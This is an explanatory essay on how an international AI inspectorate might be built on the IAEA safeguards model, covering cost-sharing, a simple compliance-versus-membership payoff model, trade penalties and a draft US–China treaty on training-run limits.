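The day after the Barbados summit, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Proposals for an AI inspectorate often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material from reactors and fuel plants. Inspectors measure the material, take samples, and install cameras and seals.

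These checks, called safeguards, cost about €150 million a year in the early 2020s, a little over a third of the agency's regular budget. Every member state has to contribute, and the agency sets their shares by adapting the UN's scale of contributions. That scale starts with each country's share of world income, reduces it for countries with low incomes per person or heavy debts, and sets a minimum and a maximum. The United States pays about a quarter of the total.

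Since the 1970s, poorer states have paid less than their normal share of safeguards costs, and richer states have made up the difference. Many poorer states had little nuclear industry to inspect and wanted the agency to spend more on helping them use nuclear technology. If their normal shares came to 20% of a €150 million budget, halving those shares would raise the other members' total from €120 million to €135 million, an increase of an eighth. In the early 2000s, members agreed to gradually reduce this relief.

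Members still argue over money, even though contributions are compulsory. The largest contributors have long resisted increases beyond inflation, although inspectors have more nuclear material to check. Some members also pay late. Since the 1980s, the United States has usually paid towards the end of the year because of when Congress releases the money, so the agency may have to operate for months without its largest contribution. A state can pay a year late every year and keep its vote, because members lose their vote only when their arrears reach the amount they owed for the previous two years.

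At the International Atomic Energy Agency, the 35-country Board of Governors, rather than the inspectors, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board reports breaches to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. This separation helps inspectors keep to technical questions, and they don't have to punish the governments that fund them. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto sanctions. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December. The Board had reported North Korea in 1993, but the council didn't impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test.

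### What would differ for AI

Nuclear inspectors look for scarce materials that they can weigh. AI inspectors could count chips, but they would also have to find out what the chips had been computing, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a forbidden model. Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium because the accounts no longer balance, but they couldn't detect copied model weights this way because the original would still be there.

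The most important difference between nuclear and AI inspection is who needs inspecting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and does not require them to accept inspections. An AI agreement with the same exemption would miss most of the developers that other countries worry about.

Cost should be a smaller problem. If 100 data centres each needed a permanent team of six, at €250,000 a year per person including equipment, inspection would cost €150 million a year. That is about what nuclear safeguards cost, and well below the $450 million that the American export control bureau requested for 2027.

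States could share the cost of inspections by national income, as they do for the IAEA, or by the number of AI chips on their territory. If inspections cost €150 million, a country with 25% of the world's income and 60% of its chips would pay €37.5 million based on income or €90 million based on chips. Charging by chips seems fairer, because inspectors would spend most of their time in the countries that have them. However, it would also give every country a reason to declare fewer chips than it has, and inspectors need accurate declarations first. National income is harder to hide and already has an accepted formula.

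### Joining an agreement and obeying it

A penalty heavy enough to stop cheating may also stop countries or companies from joining in the first place. A simple model treats these as two separate decisions. A developer can join and obey the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. Its payoffs are

obey: *V* − *C* − *qF*

cheat: *V* + *G* − *H* − *pF*

stay outside: 0

where *V* is the value of membership, *C* is the cost of obeying, *G* is what cheating brings in beyond saving that cost, and *H* is the cost of hiding it. *F* is the penalty. The inspectorate penalises a cheat with probability *p* and, by mistake, an honest member with probability *q*.

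Obeying is better than cheating if

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G* + *C* − *H*

and joining honestly is better than staying outside if

*V* > *C* + *qF*

The first condition sets a minimum penalty and the second a maximum. Suppose *V* is $5 billion, *C* is $2 billion, *G* is $3 billion and *H* is $1 billion:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of penalising an honest member | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
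|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | $8.9 billion | $60 billion |
| 20% | 5% | $26.7 billion | $60 billion |
| 50% | 15% | $11.4 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | 15% | $80 billion | $20 billion |

With good inspectors, a wide range of penalties works. With the poor inspectors in the last row, no penalty works, because deterring cheats takes more than $80 billion and anything over $20 billion drives honest developers away. Better detection lowers the minimum penalty needed to deter cheats. Fewer false accusations also lower that minimum, and they raise the maximum penalty that honest developers will accept. Spending on inspectors therefore encourages developers both to join and to comply, whereas a heavier penalty encourages compliance but discourages joining.

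Membership is also worth more when more developers belong. If *V* rises steadily from zero to $8 billion as coverage of the world's frontier AI capacity rises to 100%, and the penalty is $20 billion with a 5% chance of a false accusation, joining pays only once coverage exceeds 37.5%, so the first to join would lose money. A treaty can avoid this by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never taken effect because some of them still haven't ratified it.

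The model leaves out the free-rider problem by giving outsiders a payoff of zero. A developer or country that stays outside is also safer if the members obey the rules. If $4 billion of the $5 billion membership value is safety that outsiders enjoy too, joining adds only $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion cost of obeying. Members therefore have to offer something they can withhold from outsiders, or make staying outside more expensive.

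### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading the chemicals it controlled with non-members, and richer members later set up a fund to pay for poorer ones to switch to alternatives. Every UN member state has joined. This success somewhat overstates how well the same measures would work for AI, because chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell. Nobody has a cheap substitute for the most powerful AI models, so a country would give up more by accepting limits on them.

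In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution making those goods caused. He simulated 15 regions and found that no club with substantial emission cuts was stable without penalties. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to sustain wide membership at moderate carbon prices, but not at very high ones.

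If an AI club charged non-members a 3% tariff and foreign exporters bore half of it, a country that sells the members $200 billion of goods a year would lose about $3 billion a year by staying outside. It would therefore join if obeying the rules cost $2 billion a year. A country that sells them $50 billion would lose only $750 million, so it would stay out. Large economies could also retaliate with tariffs, and the club might break existing trade law, as Nordhaus acknowledged of climate clubs.

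A narrower penalty would keep non-members' AI products out of members' markets. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of market access, allAfrica reports. Regulators could enforce this against a company that sells subscriptions, but less effectively against openly released models, which anyone can download and run.

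Sharing benefits may be more attractive to poorer countries. Participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build their own AI expertise. Computing time is a suitable incentive because the supplier can withhold it from a country that refuses inspections. Such offers would help most in countries where a developer might otherwise build a data centre to escape stricter rules, but would do little to persuade the United States or China, which would probably be among the donors.

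### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a detailed draft agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so the ban would stop developers from training models like today's leading ones.

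An international technical body would carry out inspections. Anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, a cluster that costs roughly $400,000, would have to keep the chips in declared facilities where the body could monitor their use. The body could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, and governments could share intelligence with it. The threshold is low enough to cover many universities and small companies. Inspecting each of them separately would cost far more than the €150 million estimated above, which is a reason to gather the chips in fewer places.

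Member governments would pay for the body, while chip owners and national authorities would pay much of the cost of finding and moving the chips. If other members refused to contribute, the two leading powers might well fund the inspections on their own. Each would gain from knowing what the other was doing, and each probably spends far more than €150 million on finding out by other means.

The members, rather than the technical body, would punish violations. They could start with measures such as trade sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against a dangerous AI project, even in a country that had never joined. A single determined member could therefore act without waiting for the Security Council. But a false accusation could start a war, so the probability *q* in the model matters far more than it would for a fine. Sanctions also cost the countries that impose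 them, so members could still leave enforcement to others. Scher and co-authors accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Would rival powers admit inspectors?

Critics of such treaties argue that neither the United States nor China would let foreign inspectors into its most valuable laboratories. Inspectors might steal trade secrets or learn about military uses. The two governments have not signed even the non-binding appeals of 2026.

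The Soviet Union also refused intrusive inspections for decades, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. But the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and missiles are much easier to count than training runs. The precedent shows that rivals can agree to inspections when both want the result, but it is weak evidence of whether they want limits on AI. Xi Jinping called for a global system of AI governance in July 2026, whereas the Trump administration has emphasised lighter regulation and American leadership.

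Inspectors may not need to see the most sensitive material. Satellites can spot large data centres, chips can transmit their approximate location, and monitoring devices could record how much computing a cluster performed without copying the model. The organisation set up to verify the nuclear test ban runs a worldwide network of sensors at its members' expense, although the treaty is not in force. States could likewise start paying for AI monitoring before they agree on limits. Remote methods would miss small or well-hidden sites, and engineers would still have to show that the devices can distinguish permitted work from forbidden work.

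Even if inspectors found a breach, the guilty state might block the penalty. The United States and China, for example, could each veto penalties in the Security Council. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, over the objections of Russia and China. An AI treaty could similarly cut off a violator's access to shared chips or markets unless most members voted against doing so.

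The great powers would have to accept such a rule in advance, and the one they accepted in the Iranian case applied to another country. The United States and China might have to enforce a treaty against each other by threatening to resume whatever it had banned. That threat could deter both of them, because each would suffer from the other's breach and could respond without a third party. It would do less for a country like Barbados. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants AI to be sold on the condition that buyers can cut off a model in an emergency. A small state could use that power without anyone else's vote, but only over the models it buys.
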